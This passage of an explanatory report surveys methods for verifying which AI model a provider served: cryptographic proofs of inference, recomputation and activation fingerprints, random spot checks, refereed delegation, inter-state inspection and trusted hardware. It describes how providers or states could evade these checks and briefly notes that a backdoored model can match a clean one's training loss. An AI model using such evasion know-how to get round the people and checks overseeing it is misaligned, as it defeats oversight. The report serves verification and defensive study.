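1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5) = 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5).

The left side has a term for every lookup, and the right side has a term for every entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover used it. If the prover used a false entry such as 4, no term on the right would cancel 1/(*Z* − 4), and a random *Z* would almost certainly reveal the difference. But modulo a prime *p*, *p* copies of that entry add up to *p*/(*Z* − 4), which is zero. A long text needs hundreds of billions of lookups, far more than the value of Sable's prime, so Solberg splits them into batches of about a billion and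 keeps a separate tally for each.

Finally, the prover opens the commitments. It repeatedly folds each stretched column in half, using random numbers, until only the claimed value is left. The verifier checks the folding at 153 random places and follows the hashes from each place up to the published fingerprint. The prover derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't compute the next number until it has fixed its previous message. The prover and verifier therefore don't need to interact live, and anyone can check the proof later.

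### Why it takes so long

An ordinary server discards its intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them, but a prover has to commit to them. Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers in these results for a text of 16,384 tokens. They don't fit in the memory of either the graphics processor or the host machine, so the prover goes through the model twice and recomputes what it cannot keep.

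The proof also requires about 720 billion lookups for the same text. Many of them come from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to every earlier one. Each pair of tokens requires a committed number, a lookup and two terms in the equations, so the work for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Solberg's prover took 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each and 398 seconds for a single text of the same total length.

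Graphics processors are also poorly suited to generating proofs. Chip designers have optimised them for the low-precision multiplication that models need, whereas a prover needs exact arithmetic modulo a prime and random challenges about 124 bits long. In the slowest part of Solberg's attention proof, about half of all instructions are additions and the subtractions that bring their results back below the prime.

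The last cause is waiting, since each round of sumcheck needs a random number that depends on the previous round, so the prover can't run the rounds in parallel. Every layer has about 3,800 rounds that are too small to keep the graphics processor busy. Solberg found that stopping the graphics processor from waiting for the main processor helped most. One such change, together with software that replays identical layers, cut the proof time for a 4,096-token text from 134 to 101 seconds.

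Better engineering has already reduced the last of these causes. The first two are part of the method, although a model whose layers attend only to nearby tokens would need far fewer lookups.

### From minutes to seconds

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of LLaMa-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, over 2,048 tokens on an A100 graphics processor. According to Solberg, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. The paper doesn't give the number of tokens, so the two results can't be compared fairly. In May 2026, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's note on a talk about a faster prover, still put the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times plain inference (running a trained model).

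Anthropic released the prototype it had promised on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system, FlashProve, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a selected part of the network, here about 16 billion parameters. On one H100 graphics processor with 24 processor cores, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) compares this with an earlier system, VerInf, which by Anthropic's account took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

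Solberg's own system is nearly as recent, and his comparison divides the proving time by the parameters used and the tokens processed.

| System and model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Graphics processor | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMa-2-13B | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
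| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |

By this measure, proving became about 50 times more efficient in two years, partly because of newer hardware. Sable does worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, because attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights take the same amount of work however few experts a token uses. FlashProve benefits from being measured on short texts, where attention is a small part of the work.

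The last column matters most to a provider with a closed model. Every Sable proof opens a few of the stretched weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them all. A hospital that sends a million requests a year would receive that many within a week. The current Sable therefore suits open models, and auditors who can handle a 135 MiB proof for a 4,096-token text. FlashProve adds random masking to keep the weights secret, but each batch of proofs uses up some of the masking. After about 16 million requests, the provider has to commit to the model again, which takes about 39 minutes. Infobae notes that, despite the masking, the proof reveals the model's architecture and the time it takes to generate might leak information about the weights, a risk Anthropic left out of scope for this version.

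A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB long. Help Net Security reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or about 21 seconds on one, without a graphics processor. The hospital's requests, at about 1,000 tokens each, would just fit within that length. At 110 tokens per second, its billion tokens a year would take one H100 about 105 days. Checking every proof on a single thread would take about eight months, and the proofs would take up nearly 19 terabytes. This is a lot of work but not an unreasonable amount, and the hospital could verify only a random sample, though the provider must be ready to prove any request the hospital picks.

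Attestable, a startup, claims similar speeds. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026 and wrote that it had solved a problem people considered impossible. It reports between 53 and 77 tokens per second, the lower figure for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The company calls its benchmarks alpha results on a single H100 and lists two limitations it regards as temporary: a maximum of 16,000 tokens and matrix multiplications rounded to integers. Infobae points out that Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. FlashProve makes the claim more plausible, but a relying party should give the reported speeds little weight until someone else can run the prover.

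### Overhead against what?

Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per graphics processor across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. This baseline covers only prompt processing (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). A server reads all the tokens of a prompt at once but writes a reply one token at a time, which uses the chip less efficiently. A prover handles both kinds of token in the same way, so its overhead should be lower for requests with long replies.

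In Solberg's measurements, the overhead of proving depends heavily on the baseline. His prover takes about 22.6 milliseconds per token, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens with a reply of 512 would take about 104 seconds. An ordinary 8-bit server on the same graphics processor takes about 21 seconds to answer that request alone, so proving takes about 5 times as long. But if the server answers 32 such requests together, each takes only 1.4 seconds of server time, and the overhead rises to a factor of 74. Batching the prover's work too lowers it to about 50. Commercial providers batch their requests, so the factor of 5 understates the overhead for a commercial service.

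Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times, measured against the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B on his own serving software. Against a faster 8-bit server, his figure for a 4,096-token text is about 90 times. His results and Anthropic's are therefore closer than they appear from the headline figures. If prompts make up most of the text, a provider using either system would need roughly 50 to 100 times as much computing for the requests it proves.

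### Why per-token figures disagree

Published proving times per token differ by factors of thousands, even for a single system. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve takes about 9 milliseconds per token. But *Maverick* (2026), a paper presenting a rival method, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

Both figures are correct. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second when it proves 24 texts together, which takes 223 seconds, or about 9.3 seconds per text. Proving a single text takes 58.8 seconds because it uses the hardware less efficiently. Either way, FlashProve processes all 1,024 tokens of each text but by default checks only the one generated token that follows them. The proving time is therefore milliseconds per token processed, but about 9.3 or 58.8 seconds per token checked.

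Multiplying 58.8 seconds by the number of tokens in a reply gives an alarming total because it assumes a fresh proof for every generated token. If the hospital sends a 500-token prompt and receives a 500-token reply, proving each token afresh would require the prover to process 500 tokens, then 501, and so on up to 999, for a total of nearly 375,000. At 110 tokens per second, that would take about 57 minutes.

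But the provider already has the finished reply when it starts the proof. It can run the model once over the prompt and reply together (999 tokens), because the scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it. This pass yields the same 500 sets of scores that the model produced while writing, and the prover can check every word choice in about 9 seconds. Solberg's system works this way. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, and Ticong reports that its developers found no measurable loss of speed.

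Some published figures can't be converted even in this way. noze mentions a preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, but noze does not describe the experiment.

### Proofs of a different model

FlashProve, like Sable, proves the arithmetic of an integer version of the model, whereas commercial servers run floating-point versions. Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers took 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point server and compared each word with the integer model's first choice. No reply matched at every position, so even an honest provider would have been unable to prove a single complete reply under the strict rule.

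Small differences are enough to cause this. Solberg cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which the integer model's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match the original's throughout less than once in a thousand attempts.

FlashProve's option for stored replies tolerates some deviation from the model's first choice of word. This lets more honest replies through, but it must also let through some replies that another model wrote. A smaller model trained to imitate the approved one would often pick words within the tolerance. FlashProve does not check random word choice, and it accepts replies that the provider has cut short.

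Solberg proposes the other solution, which is to serve the integer model itself. His proof covers a whole reply, including where it stops. If the model picks words at random, the random numbers are derived from a value the customer supplies, so the provider can't choose them. The integer model is only slightly slower than the 8-bit floating-point version when one customer uses the server, but with 32 requests at once it generates text at 79% of that version's speed.

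The integer version of the model is also somewhat less accurate. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B scored 83.2% in its 16-bit original and 81.8% in the integer version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.6% and 88.0%. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, while a common 8-bit format raised it by only 0.7%. Solberg traced more than a third of the gap to the precision of one part of attention. Fixing that part would lengthen the proof by an estimated 30% to 68%.

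According to Infobae, FlashProve also has a maximum context of 1,024 tokens, far shorter than many patient records, and works only for mixtures of experts. Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced any use of it in its commercial service and describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. *FlashProve-Next*, the independent project that set the broader goal of proving production replies, ran its first experiments on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It labels each claim as a definition, an assumption, a proof, a measurement or an open question, which helps readers see how much of the design has yet to be tested at full size.

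### Who checks the checker

A proof system protects the hospital only if its verifier is correct. A mistake in one equation could let a provider get a false reply accepted every time, however large the prime. FlashProve's developers therefore used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The verifier meant for daily use is a separate C++ program. It agreed with the Lean version on every test proof, but no theorem guarantees that it always will. Help Net Security notes that nobody has formally checked the prover either. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, so the risk falls mainly on the provider. Anthropic does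 not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand.

Solberg has no machine-checked proof and relies on written proofs and tests. He altered each message of a sample proof in turn, tried proofs made with the wrong weights, and constructed forgeries that exploit numbers wrapping around the prime. The verifier rejected them all. When he removed one limit from the equations to see whether it was necessary, a forged proof passed. One missing line among hundreds can therefore break the guarantee, which is a good argument for machine-checked proofs.

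### Fine-tuning and training

A hospital might also want to know how the provider made the model, but proofs of training are much less developed than proofs of inference. Systems such as VeriLoRA prove LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The published systems handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and they also replace floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic.

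The formal statement in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns the finished model, although the name stands for a proof of training. The auditor knows the model's architecture, a set of text sequences, a training objective such as a loss function (a score for prediction errors) and a commitment to the weights. The proof shows that the committed weights achieve a stated value of that objective on those sequences, without revealing the weights. An extended version compares two states of a model, for example before and after fine-tuning.

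This is useful to someone who paid for fine-tuning and wants evidence that the model improved. It does not show which data the trainer used or whether it followed an agreed procedure. A model with a backdoor can reach the same loss as a clean one. Since the auditor's sequences are public, a provider could also train on them to get a good score.

Proving the entire training run of a leading model remains a proposal. At FlashProve's overhead, a three-month run would take more than 17 years to prove on the same hardware. Developers who spend most of their budget on training could probably accept an overhead of a few percent, but not one that doubled the cost of training. Researchers would have to cut the overhead of present methods by a factor of at least a thousand, or prove only selected parts of the run and accept a weaker guarantee.

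### What a valid proof leaves open

An integer model may not behave quite like the original. Solberg gave 1,319 mathematics problems to both versions of Qwen3-32B, a model similar in size to Qwen2.5-32B. The 16-bit original began 92 of its answers with step-by-step reasoning, while the integer version began 527 that way. Their scores were close, at 93.9% and 92.2% respectively. If the hospital's evaluator tested the original but the provider proves the integer version, the proof doesn't connect the reply to the evaluation, so the evaluator has to test the exact version that the commitment fixes.

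The hospital must also get the commitment from the evaluator or a public registry, because a provider that supplies its own can commit to any model it likes. A proof covers the complete text the model received, and Solberg's verifier needs all of it, including any standing instructions the provider placed before the hospital's question. A provider that wants to keep those instructions secret can't use the system as it is. Even if the hospital sees the instructions, it must still judge whether they are harmless, and whether any document the provider's software fetched and inserted into the prompt is true, because the proof shows only that the model processed the text correctly.

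A provider can also bias the replies by declining to answer. If the model chooses words at random, the provider could claim a fault whenever the customer's random value leads to a reply the provider dislikes, then wait for the customer to try again with a new value. Every reply the customer received would have a valid proof, but the provider would have chosen which replies to send. Solberg suggests that customers count the refusals for each prompt, or send their random values only under an agreement that obliges the provider to answer.

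## Recomputation, spot checks and tests from outside

Proving replies with current systems takes a provider roughly 50 to 100 times as much computing as serving them. Recomputation takes far less, since running the approved model a second time needs no more computing than the first run, and the checker can limit it to a small sample of requests. But the second run often gives a different reply even when the provider used the approved model.

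### Why the same input gives different words

Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions per token. Their order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. In a mixture of experts, other requests can also affect which experts process a token.

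An error this small matters only when two candidate words have nearly equal scores. It can then change which word is chosen, and the rest of the reply continues from that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which an open model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times. It always chose the word with the highest score, yet it produced 80 different replies. The company also showed that software that adds numbers in a fixed order removes much of this variation on a given chip. But providers use many kinds of chips and software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect checkers will still have to tolerate some noise.

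### Telling noise from a changed model

Like a prover, the checker can run the model once over the request and the finished reply together, so a disagreement about one word can't alter the words after it. This also takes less computing time than regenerating the reply, since servers often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text.

To choose words at random, most serving software adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. If the provider and the checker generate these numbers from the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same word. DiFR measures the gap when they don't:

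δ = max<sub>i</sub>(ℓ<sub>i</sub> + *T* g<sub>i</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>c</sub> + *T* g<sub>c</sub>).

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the checker's score for candidate *i*, g<sub>i</sub> is its random number, *T* is the temperature (the setting that controls how much the randomness counts), and *c* is the token the provider returned. Suppose the checker's totals are 5.30 for "daily", 5.28 for "twice" and 2.10 for "weekly". If the provider returned "twice", δ is 0.02, which rounding can easily cause. If it returned "weekly", δ is 3.20, which rounding rarely causes. The checker caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from known honest runs.

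Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated replies to 2,000 prompts, about a million tokens for each setup. The honest setups differed in the type and number of chips. Each dishonest setup either rounded the weights to 4 bits, stored the model's working memory of the text (its cache) in 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three, with false alarms held below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

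| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cache in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's abstract gives a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that score was calculated without a limit on false alarms. Even so, the hospital could expect to recognise a 4-bit model from two or three replies of 500 tokens. An 8-bit cache would take about 20 replies. The small change in temperature was undetectable because the honest chips already differed from one another by as much. When the checker used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

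One honest setup ran the same Qwen model on different serving software and deviated about as much as the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of their main results and argue that users must decide whether to accept such a difference. The hospital would therefore need to agree on a tolerance with the provider before checking anything.

A simpler test, which needs no shared seed, measures how probable the provider's words are, on average, according to the checker's model. It needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, such as rounded weights, and a provider can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's, this test did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the change.

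### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

When two models choose the same word, a checker can't tell from the word which one ran, but the models' internal numbers, called activations, still differ. In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the provider sends the reply with a compressed record of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. The checker runs the model over the same text and compares the resulting activations with the record. Karvonen and colleagues propose a variant, Activation-DiFR, in which both sides use the same random matrix to condense thousands of activations into a few numbers. It detected the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from four tokens.

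The fingerprints add little data. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, and TOPLOC needed 32, to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999 when the provider and checker used different chips. Even at TOPLOC's rate, the hospital's billion tokens a year would produce 32 gigabytes of fingerprints, compared with nearly 19 terabytes of FlashProve proofs.

But a fingerprint shows only that the approved model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a small model, run the large approved model over it once and send a perfect fingerprint. This could save a good deal if, as Karvonen and colleagues' own figures suggest, reading is three to five times as fast as writing. They argue that it saves nothing because the provider still has to run the large model, but that overlooks the difference in speed. Checking the words against a shared seed catches this,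 so the two methods work best together.

Both methods need the weights, so for a closed model the evaluator or a checker on the provider's premises would have to do the rerun.

### How many replies to check

The calculation is the same as for clean tests of a model's behaviour. If a fraction *f* of the replies is false, *n* random checks all miss the cheating with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one false reply is

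P = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one false reply, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). If 1% of replies are false, 299 checks are enough, and this number is practically the same for a million requests or a billion. At 1,000 tokens each, those checks cover about 300,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the computing would cost about a dollar, though keeping a trusted copy of the model ready would cost much more.

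The formula assumes a perfect check. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, 299 checks will produce about three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is again 95%. A single alarm therefore doesn't prove dishonesty. The checker has to pool evidence from many replies or re-examine the flagged ones with a stricter method, such as a cryptographic proof.

Random checks work well against a provider that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat often to save much, but they work badly against rare, targeted cheating. If the provider falsifies 100 of the hospital's million replies, it takes about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. If it falsifies a single reply, perhaps to harm one patient, 299 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require 950,000 checks.

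The provider also must not know which requests the checker will pick until it has answered them. Otherwise it can run the approved model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

### Tests of commercial services

Customers can run some of these tests without the provider's help. If a customer asks the service to choose the highest-scoring word every time (temperature zero), the provider has no random seed to share, and anyone with a copy of an open model can check the reply. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They sent 2,000 prompts to each service and scored about 500,000 tokens of replies.

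Groq's replies were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more from the reference. Karvonen and colleagues checked the replies by hand and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older hidden instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. The test did not show that any of these three services had substituted a model.

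Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, also found large differences between outside providers' use of software tools and its own reference. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some providers reached only 61–72% similarity. These results can't be combined with Zhang and colleagues' results for unofficial resellers to give a rate for the whole market, because the studies covered different kinds of provider and measured different things.

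Some differences are accidental. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its service had prevented the most likely words from being chosen. The fault went undetected for weeks, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A provider that regularly reran a sample of its own traffic would have a good chance of noticing such a fault early, so honest providers also have a reason to adopt these checks.

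A customer who can run the model but shares no seed with the service can use a method by Zhu and colleagues. It compares each of the service's replies with about 100 from the customer's own copy, but it can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original. A customer without the weights can only compare samples of text. A method by Gao and colleagues tests whether the service's replies and a trusted copy's replies come from the same distribution, but a closed model may have no trusted copy to sample from.

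A provider that wants to cheat can also behave well under test. It could use the approved model only for well-known test prompts and requests at temperature zero, and a cheaper model for everything else. If it diverts 1% of ordinary traffic, the average score changes by only a hundredth as much as it would after a complete swap, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Outside tests are therefore good at finding faults and wholesale substitution, but poor at detecting cheating by a provider that expects them.

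### Opening one path through the network

A hospital that can't run the model could still check a small part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider publicly commits to the model's weights. For each request, it also commits to the execution trace, the list of all activations in that run. The hospital then picks one output at random. The provider opens that output together with the activations and weights that feed into it, and the hospital recomputes it. The hospital then picks one of those activations and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches its own input.

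Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models typically appear only in late layers, so a random check of an isolated value in an early layer would usually miss them. Checking a complete path is less simple, but the path connects the output to an input the provider can't change.

Committing to the trace of a Llama-2-7B run took 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of the same model on the same machine. The customer checks the opened path in 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights. The trace's tables had only 64 rows, presumably one per token, so committing to one of the hospital's 1,000-token requests might take a tenth of a second.

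The speed comes from giving up cryptographic soundness. Anchuri and colleagues replace it with a separability assumption: if two models give substantially different outputs for a request, their traces also differ by a measurable amount, except with probability ε<sub>sep</sub>. If the path test overlooks such a difference with probability at most ε<sub>tst</sub>, a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's real trace escapes detection with probability at most

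ε<sub>sep</sub> + ε<sub>tst</sub>.

They tested the assumption on two small image classifiers and on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. The classifiers differed on all 176,100 random paths. The Llama versions, whose weights are very similar, also differed in every block of layers, but by as little as 0.013 in the first, so any allowance for rounding has to be smaller than that.

A provider might also forge the trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried to construct false traces for Llama-2-7B by optimisation, and in millions of evaluated paths the forgeries never came close to the honest trace. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the customer doesn't have the honest trace and instead checks whether each claimed value follows from the claimed values before it. A forger can change one activation and compute everything after it correctly. The resulting trace may be far from the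 honest one, but only the changed activation would fail the check.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if the widest layer has *N* values, a single random path can't guarantee a detection probability above 1/*N*. For a layer 4,096 values wide, the spot-check formula gives about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. At 3.4 MB each, those paths would take up about 42 GB for one reply, unless they could share data. Protecting language models against arbitrary forgery remains an open problem, so for now the method suits customers who are more worried about cheap substitutes than sabotage.

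### Two servers and a referee

If the hospital can send its request to two servers, it can get a much stronger guarantee by assuming only that at least one of them is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this approach, called refereed delegation, and Anchuri and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. If the servers agree, the hospital accepts the answer. If they disagree, each commits to its full list of intermediate values, and a referee compares the two lists at the midpoint. If the lists differ there, the first disagreement is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. The referee keeps halving the list until one step remains, then computes that step itself. For a run with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

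The honest server always wins, however elaborate the other's forgery, so this method also works against targeted cheating. But it doubles the computation, because every request has to run twice. It also needs arithmetic that gives exactly the same result on both servers, since two honest servers would disagree whenever their chips rounded differently. For a closed model, the provider would have to let an independent company run its weights. If the provider owned both servers, they could return the same false answer, and the referee would not be called because there would be no disagreement.

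### Verification as a by-product of privacy

A hospital that already hides its prompts from the provider can use that secrecy to test the provider. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, add three test tokens at random positions in the encrypted prompt. The model keeps them separate from the real text, so they don't affect the reply. The hospital then compares the provider's outputs for these tokens with the correct ones, which a trusted party computed in advance. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, and with a 100-token prompt, its chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 177,000.

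The comparison can detect a single step of further training, which changed the outputs by at least 471 on the distance measure Pal and colleagues use, while harmless rounding changed them by at most 10.9. But a provider can leave out part of the work without being caught. If it skips one random token of the 103, it passes 97% of the time.

To prevent this, a second version adds one of 100 secret patterns to the real tokens and checks that the pattern can be recovered from the output at every position. Recovery succeeds about 99% of the time. If that rate applies to each position and the errors are independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would fail the check 72% of the time, so a usable version would have to allow some errors.

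Pal and colleagues ran the second version with a form of secure multi-party computation that splits the prompt into shares for two servers. A one-token answer from Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds, compared with 370 for zkLLM, and 100 tokens took about 38 minutes. Newer proof systems are faster than zkLLM and can cover a whole reply at once, so the method has probably lost its speed advantage. It makes most sense for a customer who is paying for the privacy anyway. The weights must be public, and if the two servers pool their shares, both the privacy and the check fail.

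### Rival states without a shared chip

Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI might not accept any of these arrangements, since neither would trust a chip the other had made. Cankaya proposes a way around this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The inspecting state would install network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic to and from the other state's AI servers and turn it into hashes. Only the hashes would leave the building, and the state running the servers would store the traffic.

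Later, the inspecting state would pick some hashes at random. The operating state would have to load the matching data into a sealed computer system on its own site, which would check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation. If the declared model and inputs did not reproduce the recorded traffic, something else had been running. The system would release only an answer in a format both states had agreed on, such as whether the model was on a list of permitted models.

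Each state would trust only its own processors. The operating state would receive a copy of everything the taps sent out and recompute the hashes, which would expose any tap leaking secrets. In the sealed system, both sides' machines would check each other's results. The states would have to jointly inspect only the parts without digital logic, such as optical splitters and one-way cables. Cankaya considers a mutually trusted chip unrealistic, because researchers have hidden malicious circuits in chips without adding any components, and arms-control experts have had little success in three decades of trying to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections.

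The draft relies on deterrence. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret will refrain if

P × *L* > *G*,

where P is the chance of detection, *L* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspector, who needs to catch only one violation. That is convincing for a secret training run, which would generate a great deal of traffic. The draft also names a harder case, in which a state uses a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. A million random checks have a 95% chance of catching this only if at least three in a million jobs are violations. A few conversations about a weapon could be rarer than that, and the states would first have to agree on how a program recognises a forbidden purpose. The records would at least remain available, so better software could search them again years later.

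Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism, and one reader objected that the proposal still needs a trusted way to track chips, because a government working with its own companies could build a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed but treats this as a separate problem with mostly political solutions. The gap is serious because sampling can't help at a site without taps.

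The draft itself raises two further problems. First, a state could rehearse attacks on a copy of the equipment until they worked reliably. Cankaya answers that an attack would still have to defeat every layer of protection at once, each time the state used it. Second, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray could also cause a mismatch, which gives a cheater an excuse and could bring an honest state under suspicion. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but does not settle the procedure.

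Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. These are targets for a design on paper, and they leave out the cost of the guards and inspectors needed to make sure nobody rewires the taps.

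## Trusted hardware in benchmarks, attacks and deployed services

Cankaya's draft is for states that refuse to trust each other's chips. A hospital can usually accept a processor from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, so a trusted execution environment can give it both confidentiality and evidence of which model ran. The provider loses between a few percent and about a third of its speed, whereas a proof would need 50 to 100 times as much computing. But the evidence is reliable only while the secrets inside the chip stay protected, and since October 2025 researchers have repeatedly extracted those secrets or made a chip sign false reports.

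### One attested request

Suppose the provider runs the approved model on a rented cloud server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA graphics processors. Intel and NVIDIA fused a secret key into each of their chips during manufacture. According to NVIDIA, software, firmware and the host system never have access to the key in its chips. Each vendor certifies that the keys derived from this secret belong to a genuine chip, so anyone can trace a signature made with them back to the vendor.

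On a server like this, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the host doesn't have. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how the hardware records what such a machine loads. It hashes each piece of software before running it and mixes the result into a register:

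R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(code)).

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program can't erase the record that it was loaded. The final value is the measurement. The developer can make the measurement cover the model too by writing the commitment to the approved weights into the startup software, which then loads only weights that match it.

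The hospital's software sends the server a new random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, the measurement, its firmware versions and a public encryption key that the virtual machine has just created. The provider can't reuse a report from when the server was clean, because it would contain the wrong number. Each graphics processor signs its own report, which the virtual machine collects and attaches.

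The hospital's software checks the signatures, confirms that the vendors have not revoked the keys, and rejects firmware with known flaws. It then compares the measurement with the one the evaluator published for the approved system. The provider's key server makes the same checks before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, to keep the cloud host from copying them. The hospital then encrypts the patient record so that only the virtual machine can read it, and the virtual machine encrypts the reply. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

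### Whom the hospital still trusts

The hospital trusts Intel and NVIDIA to have designed the isolation correctly and to guard their keys. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid reports without the chip. Outsiders can check little of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, concludes that the system's complexity and lack of public specifications make it hard to verify thoroughly.

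The hospital also trusts whoever runs the building to keep intruders away from the hardware, because the chip vendors don't promise full protection against physical attacks.

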